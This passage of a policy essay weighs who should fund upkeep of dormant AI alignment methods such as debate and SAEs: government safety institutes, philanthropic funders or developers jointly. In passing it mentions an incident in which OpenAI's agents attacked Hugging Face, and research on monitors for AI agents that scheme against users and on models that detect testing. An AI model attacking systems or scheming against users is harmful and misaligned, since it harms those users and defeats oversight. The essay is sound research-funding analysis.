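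The upkeep budget also needs protection from being diverted to other uses. A dormant method has nothing to sell, but its maintainers will look underemployed in quiet years, and their employer will want them on other projects. The oil reserve sensibly handles a similar problem by sometimes lending oil to companies, which must return it with a premium. A maintenance team could lend out its people on similar terms, with a right to recall them within a few days.

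The payer should choose the date of each drill, and the team should learn of it only when the clock starts. The score should cover every stage, as Transportation Command's did. For example, a fund might have ten methods, eight of which have working code and someone available who understands it. If six of those run on the new model by the deadline, and three of the six beat the simplest rival, the fund has three usable methods. A team that reported only whether the code ran would have claimed six.

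Testing several methods at once is also worthwhile, because a crisis may create demand for more than one. Two teams might be relying on the same engineer or the same computers, and separate drills would not reveal this. Each drill needs money set aside for repairs and a short deadline for its report. The Crimson Contagion exercise exposed weaknesses, but the government learned of them too late to act.

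Reserve ships sometimes carry real cargo, which gives their crews practice and reveals faults that an inspection would miss. In a 2026 exercise, one of these ships took military equipment from Puerto Rico to Mississippi, according to DVIDS's *Fort to Port to the Front Lines*.

For a dormant method, rotation would mean using it in teaching and in tests of open-weight models. Students on a course such as ARENA could run a small debate experiment each year on current open models. Researchers testing a new monitoring tool could include SAEs as a standard comparison. Either would reveal broken code early and teach a few new people the method, at little extra cost. But students work with small models and short deadlines, so a method could work in the classroom for years and still fail at the scale of a frontier model.

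Some methods, like many of the stockpile's antidotes, will have no ordinary use and will depend entirely on drills to stay usable. It is also a mistake to assume that a popular method needs no support. The stockpile skipped masks because anyone could buy them, and a payer might skip a method because many academics are working with it. But in an emergency, several developers may want the same few academics.

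Ventilator maintenance stopped in the gap between two contracts, and the oil reserve's managers say uncertain annual budgets make it hard to plan repairs. The three-year contract sketched earlier would therefore need a renewal decision at least a year before it ends. The outgoing team should also stay until its successor has passed a drill. When the Department of Energy replaced the company running the oil reserve in 2025, the losing side protested, as happened with the ventilators. But the old contractor kept working, and the two companies then spent two months on the handover. For a method that costs $1 million a year, a two-month overlap would cost about $170,000.

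A team on a long contract may do poor work because its money is guaranteed. The company responsible for the unreachable valves had run the oil reserve since 2014. So the payer should keep the right to replace the team after failed drills.

### Where the comparison fails

Oil keeps for decades, and its uses are well known. In warm caverns it builds up gases that make it harder to deliver, but engineers understand the problem and refineries still want the oil. A dormant alignment method, however, can become useless after a single change in how developers train their models. If that change is private, drills on open-weight models may not reveal the problem, so a payer could maintain a method perfectly for five years and find in a crisis that it no longer applies.

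A dormant method may also never have worked at scale. Ships have been to sea before they go into reserve, but a fund for dormant methods would have to consider methods with almost no comparable record. In the earlier rule, the chance of working (*q*) would be nearly 1 for a well-maintained ventilator, compared with the invented 0.2 for a dormant method. Maintenance can stop *q* from falling, but only a serious test on a large model can show whether it was ever high. For a method that no developer has tried, the money would be better spent on that test than on several years of drills.

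AI emergencies are also harder to predict. The stockpile's planners had a century of outbreaks to learn from and still prepared for the wrong disease. They assumed doctors would recognise influenza by its symptoms, so they stocked few diagnostic tests, but the coronavirus spread through people who had no symptoms. Nobody has a comparable record of AI failures to plan from. This favours keeping a range of methods with different weaknesses over perfecting one or two, even though each will then get less money.

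A dormant method is much easier to keep than oil in one respect, because using it doesn't deplete it. It needs no equivalent of the $20 billion required to refill the oil caverns, so nearly all the money can go to upkeep and testing.

The government also controls the release of its reserves. A president can order oil onto the market, and in 2020 governors were asking for ventilators before the stockpile had enough to send. With alignment methods, the developer decides whether to use a method that someone else has maintained, and it may prefer its own. It is therefore more important to agree with developers beforehand on what evidence would persuade them to use a reserve method. Otherwise the payer may maintain one that nobody uses even when it is needed.

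## Should government safety institutes pay?

Several governments run *safety institutes*, which test advanced AI models and research their risks. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best funded and already pays outside researchers to work on alignment. But its grants are for new research, and a proposal to maintain existing methods would have little chance of winning one under the current rules.

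### What the UK institute funds now

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies, including some AI developers. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients can also get cloud computing and regular help from one of the institute's researchers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so about one in thirteen succeeded.

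The grants are short. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those the institute funds directly. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, won a two-year grant that pays five researchers to study full time whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

The three projects the institute highlighted from the first round are all new research. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives to AI control. A Stanford team is testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. Other awards may include a little upkeep, but the rules make that unlikely.

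| Alignment Project rule | Effect on upkeep |
|---|---|
| Proposals must be original and more than an incremental improvement | Excludes routine porting and retesting |
| Most projects should last 6 to 24 months | Funding ends after a few generations of models |
| Grants do not cover training | The team cannot train a successor |
| Grants do not cover contingency costs | There is no reserve for urgent repairs |
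| The agreement ends if the applicant moves to another university | The method loses its funding when its expert changes jobs |
| Grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries | Pays for what is probably the largest expense |
| Funders get a permanent, royalty-free licence to the results | They can pass a method to a new team |

The biggest obstacle is the requirement that work be original. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants how their work would be novel, and a proposal must pass all five of the project's criteria. A proposal to retest an old method would fail on novelty, however useful the result, as it would with academic reviewers.

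The AI Security Institute could fix this cheaply with a separate call for proposals. Its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000, already has a more suitable criterion. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund is for research that would not happen without its money, which describes almost all upkeep of dormant methods. But the fund also asks for innovative work, so the institute would have to drop that condition.

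The existing rules do suit a first serious test of an untried method, since £1 million and free computing would cover much of the cost. The institute's researchers could also help design the test so that a developer would take the result seriously.

### Can the institutes afford upkeep?

An opinion column in Mint puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. If both figures are right, the £240 million should last between three and four years. Fully maintaining ten methods, at the invented price of $1 million each used earlier, would cost less than £10 million a year, under a sixth of the annual budget. It would use up the entire budget of the equivalent US agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the column puts at $10 million a year.

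In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government presented the money as part of a plan to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from cyberattacks, biological threats and new dangers from AI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, lists it as part of a security package of at least £415 million, with the rest going to biosecurity, a national "cyber shield" and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities.

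The announced uses don't include alignment research or the upkeep of alignment methods, and neither account gives a breakdown of the £120 million. The extra money still makes it easier for the institute to set aside a small sum for unused methods without cutting its testing. The objection that a government institute can't afford upkeep is therefore weak in the UK but strong in the US.

### Inspect, a tool that a public body maintains

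The institute already maintains Inspect, a widely used, free and open-source program for testing AI models that it released in May 2024. A test written in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model and a way of scoring the answers, and the same test can run on models from different companies. The institute's engineers lead the maintenance, and outside programmers contribute fixes and new tests. METR, which previously used its own software, now uses Inspect to measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

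Inspect shows that a safety institute can keep shared tools working for everyone. But the institute also depends on Inspect for its own work, so if a new model breaks the program, staff will notice within days and have good reason to repair it. Nobody at the institute would notice if a method that no one uses broke, so maintaining it would require someone whose job is to check.

Inspect could reduce the cost of some of that checking. A maintainer could write a debate experiment as an Inspect test with fixed questions, rules and scoring, and the institute could run it on every new model along with its usual tests. This would show whether debates still make AI judges more accurate, for little more than the cost of computing. Experiments with human judges would still be needed, and Inspect would help less with SAEs, because each model needs new ones first.

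### How much is upkeep worth to one government?

The main argument for public money is that a government has reason to count all the losses a delay causes its citizens, while a single developer ignores most of them. In the original example, upkeep prevents an expected $5 million a year in such losses worldwide.

But most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. If losses are proportional to the size of each economy, the UK, with about 3% of the world economy, would save about $150,000 a year from full upkeep, far less than the $1 million cost. Even an archive, which costs $100,000 a year and is worth $2 million worldwide, would be worth only $60,000 to the UK. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so full upkeep would be worth about $1.25 million a year to it. The US government therefore has a stronger reason to pay than the UK government, but its institute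 has a smaller budget.

These figures depend on the invented ones, and the assumption about economies is crude. A government might also have other motives, such as influence over how other countries use AI. The UK already spends more generously than this calculation would justify, since the Alignment Project is open to researchers in any country. Still, when governments pay, free riding moves from companies to countries, which is a good reason for several institutes to share the cost.

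### What an institute has that other payers lack

Judging whether a method still works takes expertise, and the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its researchers already advise grant recipients and follow their progress, usually in monthly calls. A panel that excludes those researchers assesses the full applications. The same division would suit a fund for dormant methods, with one group helping a team prepare for a drill and another judging the result.

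The institute also tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Early access would let it check some methods on the private models that would eventually use them, which outside researchers usually can't do. But access for testing a model's abilities may not include its weights, which both SAEs and debate training require.

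The UK's institute has no product to sell, so it has little reason to favour one company's method. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave a related reason for creating it, that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. But the institute is not perfectly neutral, because it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access. It might therefore hesitate to publish a finding that a dormant method works better than one a developer uses. Such a finding would be harder to soften if the criteria were agreed before the tests and published.

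The institute recently warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The warning is a reason to maintain methods that fail in different ways from current ones, and to test whether they do, since a dormant method may have the same limitations.

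### Short plans and changing priorities

The Alignment Project shows how quickly a public programme's plans can change. When the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. The institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same expectation and specified 2026. The project's home page now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A gap of a year or more between rounds is an inconvenience for new research, but in that time the only person who knows a dormant method's code could take another job.

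Government institutes' mandates also change. In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by DSIT, the department that funds the institute. The minister, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and on alignment he seems to have been right, because the Alignment Project opened five months later. The US government also renamed its institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

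British politics currently favours the institute. Burnham, who took office in July 2026, wants an international agreement on AI at the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He has also promised to publish details of proposed international standards from the institute. That attention could bring money for upkeep, but it could equally keep the institute's staff busy with standards. A later prime minister might also be less interested in either upkeep or standards.

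The greatest pressure on the institute probably comes from urgent tests. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least five models. A manager will test a model that millions of people will use next week before retesting a method that nobody uses, and each time that is probably the right choice. But if managers keep making that choice for two years, the institute will in effect have abandoned the method without anyone deciding to.

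### Losing access to the models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK institute access first, although it had shared the model with similar organisations in the US. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had received access.

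Later that month the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that this policy already applied to every new frontier model.

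The White House reversed the restriction in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Indian Express reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access, but Narayan conceded that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

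Maintenance on open-weight models would have continued through this episode, because it needs no permission from any developer or foreign government. Only the last stage, checking a method on the developer's own model, would have stopped. A few weeks without access usually matters little, but it could outlast a pause in training like OpenAI's in September, which lasted only 11 days.

The restrictions could also keep people out. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. If a similar rule applied and all the experts on a method worked in Britain, they might be unable to help install it on an American company's model, even if the company asked them to. A British institute that pays for upkeep should therefore make sure that somebody in the US can also use the method.

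### What a long contract can fix

Most of these problems are easier to manage if the institute pays an outside team to maintain the methods. It could sign a contract with a university or a nonprofit laboratory, set aside all the money for the contract at the start, and limit its own role to choosing methods and judging drills. The NHS has signed contracts of up to ten years to keep antibiotics available, so a British public body can commit money for that long.

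The institute should write this contract differently from its research grants. It should fund a post, so that the work continues when the person holding it leaves. The contract should also allow spending on training a successor and on a small reserve for repairs. The institute pays its grants monthly, after the work is done and subject to progress reports, which suits a university but could leave a small nonprofit short of cash. Paying quarterly in advance, and withholding the next payment after a failed drill, would be just as strict and fairer to a small team.

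The licence in the Alignment Project's terms is worth keeping because it lets the funders use the results and license them to others. The institute could then move a method to another team if the first team performed badly or closed. The licence should cover everything in the method's archive, not only the code.

A ring-fenced contract protects against a tight year and against managers who want to reassign the maintainers, because the team works for another employer. It gives much less protection against a change of mandate. A new government would usually have to pay to end the contract early, but it can refuse to renew it. An early decision on renewal would not oblige the government to continue, but it would give the team time to find another funder.

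Urgent testing would still take time from the few institute staff who judge drills. Ten methods, each drilled twice a year, would give them 20 results to assess. If each result took a specialist two weeks, that would be 40 weeks of work a year, or nearly one full-time post. The institute should create that post in advance, because otherwise judging will be delayed whenever a new model arrives.

A contract with a university cannot secure access to a developer's model. The best remedy would be an agreement with the developer to give any method that passes its drills a trial on a private model, run by the developer's own engineers if outsiders can't have access. The drill in which an outside engineer uses only the documentation would be good preparation. If that engineer can get the method running without help, the developer's staff probably can too, and nobody from the British team would need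 access to the model.

### Sharing the work between institutes

In November 2024 the US, the UK, seven other countries and the European Union launched an international network of safety institutes. Its original members account for more than half of the world economy. On the same assumption as before, upkeep of one method would be worth more than $2.5 million a year to them together and would cost $1 million. Without the US, the other members would account for about 30% of the world economy, and upkeep would still be worth about $1.5 million a year to them.

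The Canadian and Australian institutes already back the Alignment Project alongside the UK's. A shared upkeep fund could use the same arrangement, with each government contributing roughly in proportion to its economy. The UK would then pay around a tenth of the non-American bill, or at most about £1 million a year for ten methods. On the original example's figures, it would gain more than it spent.

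Members could also divide the methods among themselves. One institute might maintain debate and another a set of monitoring tools, each through a local university, while all of them ran drills on the same open-weight models. Each team could then try to revive another team's method from its documentation. This would test the documentation and ensure that people in at least two countries know each method, so a cut in one country's budget would not end the work. The US should be one of those countries for any method likely to run on American models.

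This arrangement has drawbacks. Ten governments may take longer to agree on a contract than the UK does alone, and the NHS's second round of antibiotic contracts was already slow. The smaller institutes may have no staff to spare. The US is the most valuable partner and perhaps the least predictable, since Donald Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Paying jointly for maintenance is not regulation, and it doesn't require any country to give up control over its companies' models. The plan should still be designed to work without American money. At first, the US institute should contribute only what the others can't replace, a team allowed to test a method on an American developer's private model.

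The UK institute could start without waiting for the whole network, spending a small part of its new money on archives and drills for two or three methods. It could invite Canada and Australia to join because they already fund alignment research with it. Three archives would cost $0.3 million a year in the earlier example. If a drill showed that a method needed a full-time maintainer, the institutes could use that evidence when asking the other governments to share the cost.

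## Should philanthropic funders pay?

Geoffrey Irving, who was first author on the 2018 debate paper, was the UK institute's chief scientist until he left in 2026 to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Several members of the institute's alignment team went with him. In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which gives away money on behalf of wealthy donors. The grant is roughly four times what the institute's Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

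Philanthropic funders clearly have enough money for upkeep. It is less clear that they would spend it on methods nobody uses.

### What Resolution works on

Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution was approaching 30 staff in August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Its research areas include debate, theories of how neural networks learn, game theory, and ways of estimating what a model knows. Resolution argues that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and it wants to pursue approaches the companies neglect.

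Anthropic's account of its interpretability work partly supports this. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into components, as SAEs do. It now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the need for tools that read activations more urgent. A developer planning 18 months ahead has little reason to maintain older activation-reading tools it no longer uses, but a donor could pay to maintain them.

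Debate is the dormant method closest to Resolution's interests. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the leading developers all plan to use some version of scalable oversight, so methods related to debate may already be in use. But he thinks no method now in use is certain to work at scale, and he described two obstacles for debate.

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, found the first obstacle by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there was an error somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real error would be easy to point out. Barnes had fixed earlier loopholes but got stuck on this one, and Irving says there is still no good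 solution. The second obstacle is that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

Porting and retesting would not remove either obstacle, so debate needs research before it needs much upkeep. The second obstacle does suggest a cheap test of how many turns each new generation of models can sustain before accuracy falls. A sudden improvement would give developers a reason to reconsider debate.

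Resolution's work keeps people in practice with debate, and keeping people in practice is one of the harder parts of upkeep. It does the same for an older line of theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen explains that five researchers will continue the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's tradition of studying how idealised agents reason and make decisions. Theory doesn't need porting, so maintaining it consists almost entirely of employing people who understand it. Gillen thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and few company managers would approve a project with that limitation.

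The base grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to others, partly for outside alignment research and partly for shared infrastructure "that we depend on". The announcement describes this as a plan and doesn't name any recipients. Like Sentry's donations to open-source projects, the infrastructure money wouldn't reach methods that nobody uses. The share for outside research could cover a dormant method, but nothing requires it to.

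### How the main funders choose

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The update doesn't discuss maintaining existing methods. It encourages strong grantees to propose bigger budgets and introduces Project Tailwind, a scheme to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects.

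The Survival and Flourishing Fund, set up by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure that might suit upkeep better. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026), by a blogger who has taken part in the process four times, describes it. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The evaluators then take turns giving money to whichever applicant would do the most good with the next dollar, according to their own curves. The curve for an archive that costs $100,000 a year would start high and drop to zero at $100,000. The archive would need only one enthusiastic evaluator, whereas a committee would probably require a majority.

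Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same procedure, expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Donors giving at least $100,000 a year can take part and bring their own evaluators, so a donor who cares about upkeep could bring someone who knows the methods. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. For a $100,000 archive that is $2,000, enough for about 13 hours at the rate Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. That is probably enough time to check that the archive is complete, but not to judge whether a method still works. Evaluators in the older fund are short of time too. Zvi (2025) admitted in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb.

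The OpenAI Foundation is the newest large funder. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, named "AI resilience" as one of the foundation's main areas. It is unclear whether that could include upkeep. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, helps to fund the Alignment Project, which requires original work and so excludes routine retesting.

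Outside AI, some funders of science pay for maintenance. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative started a programme in 2019 for open-source software that biomedical researchers rely on, and the UK has a Research Software Maintenance Fund. These are useful precedents for persuading a board that maintenance deserves its own grant, but both are for software that researchers already use.

| Recipient | Amount | Length |
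|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, from Coefficient Giving | More than $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, from Coefficient Giving | $68 million | Three years |
| Charities recommended by GiveWell, from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4.5 billion | 2026 to 2028 |
| Community groups, from the Marguerite Casey Foundation | A quarter of each group's budget | Five years |

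The GiveWell figure comes from Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, and the last row comes from the Associated Press article *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually*. Two or three years of funding is much better than the six months PHP's security post received, but a dormant method probably needs a five-year post.

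### Would upkeep clear the bar?

To merit a donor's money, upkeep would have to do more good than the next best grant, which is a harder test than being worth more than it costs. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), for example, Berger describes the organisation's traditional approach as moving money between causes until an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in each.

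Suppose the next best AI safety grant prevents $10 of losses per dollar (another invented figure). In the original example, full upkeep returns $5.25 per dollar, so a donor should turn it down. An archive costs $0.1 million a year and is worth $2 million, or $20 per dollar, so the donor should fund it. If AI agents can do the rebuilding, adding full upkeep to an archive returns just over $1 per extra dollar. On these figures, a donor would fund many archives and very little else, except for methods that agents can't rebuild quickly.

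Small grants also take up staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its work, rather than money. Its technical safety team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million in 2025, an average of less than $800,000. A $300,000 grant to keep one archive for three years might take almost as long to investigate as a grant many times larger. It would be easier to give an intermediary $15 million to keep 30 archives for five years. Staff would have to investigate only the intermediary, which could employ people who know the methods to choose the archives.

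### Paying before a crisis

Redwood Research is the best evidence that philanthropy can pay to have skilled people available before an emergency. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger said that this capacity clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. However, Redwood was doing active research, so it isn't an example of maintaining an unused method.

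Philanthropic funders can approve grants quickly, but they may not be quick enough to help during a short pause in training. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve its initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, and approval for Resolution took six weeks. Both are much faster than the NHS's six to eight months for an antibiotic contract. But OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so even the fastest donor would have approved a grant after training restarted, and the team would still have had to hire somebody. Fast approval is more useful for rescuing a method when its last expert is about to take another job.

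Donors can also accept low odds. Berger told Smith that his organisation took up AI safety a decade ago because it saw a low probability of a very large outcome, and he thinks philanthropy suits causes that have neither a market nor a majority of voters behind them. Dormant methods fit that description. His letter cites a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that later became MATS, a research training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. A success like this doesn't show how often such grants fail, though. The results of upkeep may also be harder to show. A funder can point to a training programme's growth, but in a year without a crisis, the only result it can show from maintaining a method is a passed drill.

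Donors can accept failure, so they are a good source of money for the first serious test of an untried method. A negative result is useful because it gives everyone else a reason to stop paying for the method. Resolution says it is looking for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for solutions.

### A few donors, with shares in AI companies

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the money Coefficient Giving has distributed. In 2025, donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures, contributed a little over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. If Resolution used its regranting budget to maintain a method, that method would depend on the couple's continued interest, Coefficient Giving's strategy and Resolution's priorities.

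Those priorities can change quickly. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his teams might concentrate on building organisations that could grow later. A few months later, the organisation expected to nearly triple its AI giving. This was good news for AI safety researchers, but a funder that can raise its plans this quickly can also cut them quickly. Berger writes in his letter that he wants to keep the ability to pivot. That makes sense for a funder looking for the best new opportunity, but it makes the funding hard to rely on for work that takes ten years.

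The Marguerite Casey Foundation's grants suggest a partial remedy. Four donors could each pay a quarter of a team's budget for five years, with their grants ending in different years. If the budget were $1 million a year, each donor would commit $1.25 million. If one donor left, the team would lose a quarter of its income and have time to find a replacement. Free riding among the donors would remain a problem.

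More donors may be on the way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of money to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets, or about $40 billion a year if donors spent a tenth annually. Anthropic was due to list in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Berger avoided predicting how much of the money would reach Coefficient Giving.

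Many of these donors will own shares in the developers. Coefficient Giving has AI investments and has promised some future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares might hesitate to fund a drill that could show an old method catching misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tools miss. But a donor with shares in several developers bears more of the loss from a delay than any one developer does, and so has a stronger financial reason to pay for upkeep. An independent panel that publishes its results without showing them to donors first would remove most of this conflict of interest.

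The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case. Paul Christiano, another of the debate paper's three authors, is on its board and on the committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. The foundation therefore has the clearest conflict of interest among these funders, and perhaps the best chance of getting a dormant method tested on a private model.

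Other donors can't require a developer to open its models to a team they fund. Resolution expects developers to refuse access to organisations that haven't invested heavily in security, and thinks some won't be free to decide for themselves. A team of two maintaining one method can't spread the cost of security over many projects, as a large organisation can. Donors should probably place small teams inside larger organisations, such as Resolution or Redwood, and pay for their security as well as their salaries. Irving's plan for the last stage is to give developers a tested algorithm and let their engineers replicate it.

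### Should a donor endow a method?

An endowment seems to solve the problem of short grants. A donor gives a large sum once, a trustee invests it, and the returns fund the team. If the team can spend 4% of the fund each year, a yearly budget of $1 million requires $25 million ($1 million ÷ 0.04). At 5%, it requires $20 million. Associated Press reports that most private foundations in the US pay out about 5%, the legal minimum, and that many in philanthropy believe a higher rate would shorten a foundation's life.

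These sums assume that costs rise no faster than inflation, which is optimistic for a team of AI researchers. If the investments earn 4% a year after inflation and the team's costs grow 2% a year faster than inflation, the fund needs $1 million ÷ (0.04 − 0.02), or $50 million. A fund that spends all its money over a fixed period needs much less capital.

| Plan, with investments earning 4% after inflation | Capital needed now |
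|---|---|
| $1 million a year for ever | $25 million |
| The same, with costs growing 2% a year faster than inflation | $50 million |
| $1 million a year for ten years | $8.1 million |
| $1 million a year for five years | $4.5 million |
| An archive at $0.1 million a year for ever | $2.5 million |

Endowing a single method would usually be a mistake. Under the earlier rules for retiring methods, a payer might stop full upkeep after two generations of models, perhaps within a year or two, leaving $25 million tied to a method it no longer wanted. Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years. If that happens, the money may matter most early on, but an endowment would spend only about $5 million in its first five years. Spending the $25 million over the same period would fully maintain five methods, with some interest left over.

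A donor who wants permanence could endow the archive instead. An endowment of $25 million would maintain one method for ever or archive ten, and the trustees could replace a retired method without returning to the donor. Archives lose less with age than skills do, since a recipe and a set of tests remain readable after the people who wrote them have left. The work that needs a permanent organisation is small: keeping the list of methods, organising the drills and telling a developer whom to call.

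A philanthropic fund that maintains unused alignment methods should sell any donated AI shares soon after receiving them. A serious AI failure could halt a developer's training and cut its share price in the same week, so a fund that still held the shares would lose money just as developers started asking for its methods.

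## Should frontier developers pay together?

Donors and governments can pay for upkeep, but only a developer can give maintainers access to its models. Developers would also be the ones to use a revived method, and if they all paid into a shared fund, fewer of them would wait for a rival to pay. Some already share the cost of safety research.

### What developers already fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its AI Safety Fund has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from those four companies and donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The second of the fund's two grant rounds gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors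 to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. All 11 projects appear from their titles to be new research.

The remaining money is probably less than $5 million, since the first round also came out of the total. The Forum is keeping it for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That wording could cover a first serious test of an untried method or building an archive, but not a five-year post. Before a crisis, it is also hard to describe a method that nobody uses as an urgent bottleneck.

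OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to the UK institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions other industry backers and says that the gift doesn't influence which projects win funding. OpenAI wants to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale, and work that is uncorrelated with its own. Those reasons would also justify paying for upkeep, but the Alignment Project's originality requirement rules it out. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $0.1 million a year per archive, the same money would have maintained 15 archives for five years.

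Developers are more generous with access to their models than with cash. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each promised £100 million in credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, and Google DeepMind offered its experts' time and the use of its Gemini models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. Together, the credits are worth about 35 times OpenAI's cash gift to the Alignment Project, though they probably cost the companies less than their face value. Such credits could pay for debate experiments but not for work on SAEs, which needs deeper access.

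Anthropic may soon be able to give more on its own. In October it said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could support donations to nonprofits, but Anthropic has not yet said who will run it, and the area it singled out was AI's effect on workers.

### How rival oil companies share emergency equipment

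In April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and leaked oil for 86 days before engineers capped it. Six days after the capping, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips promised to build a system to contain future blowouts. They committed $1 billion to the initial costs and expected to pay for operation and maintenance as well, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*. Claims Journal (2010) reported that a new nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), would run the system. An October 2010 presentation from the LSU Center for Energy Studies, *The Marine Well Containment System*, ended with the hope that the system would never be used.

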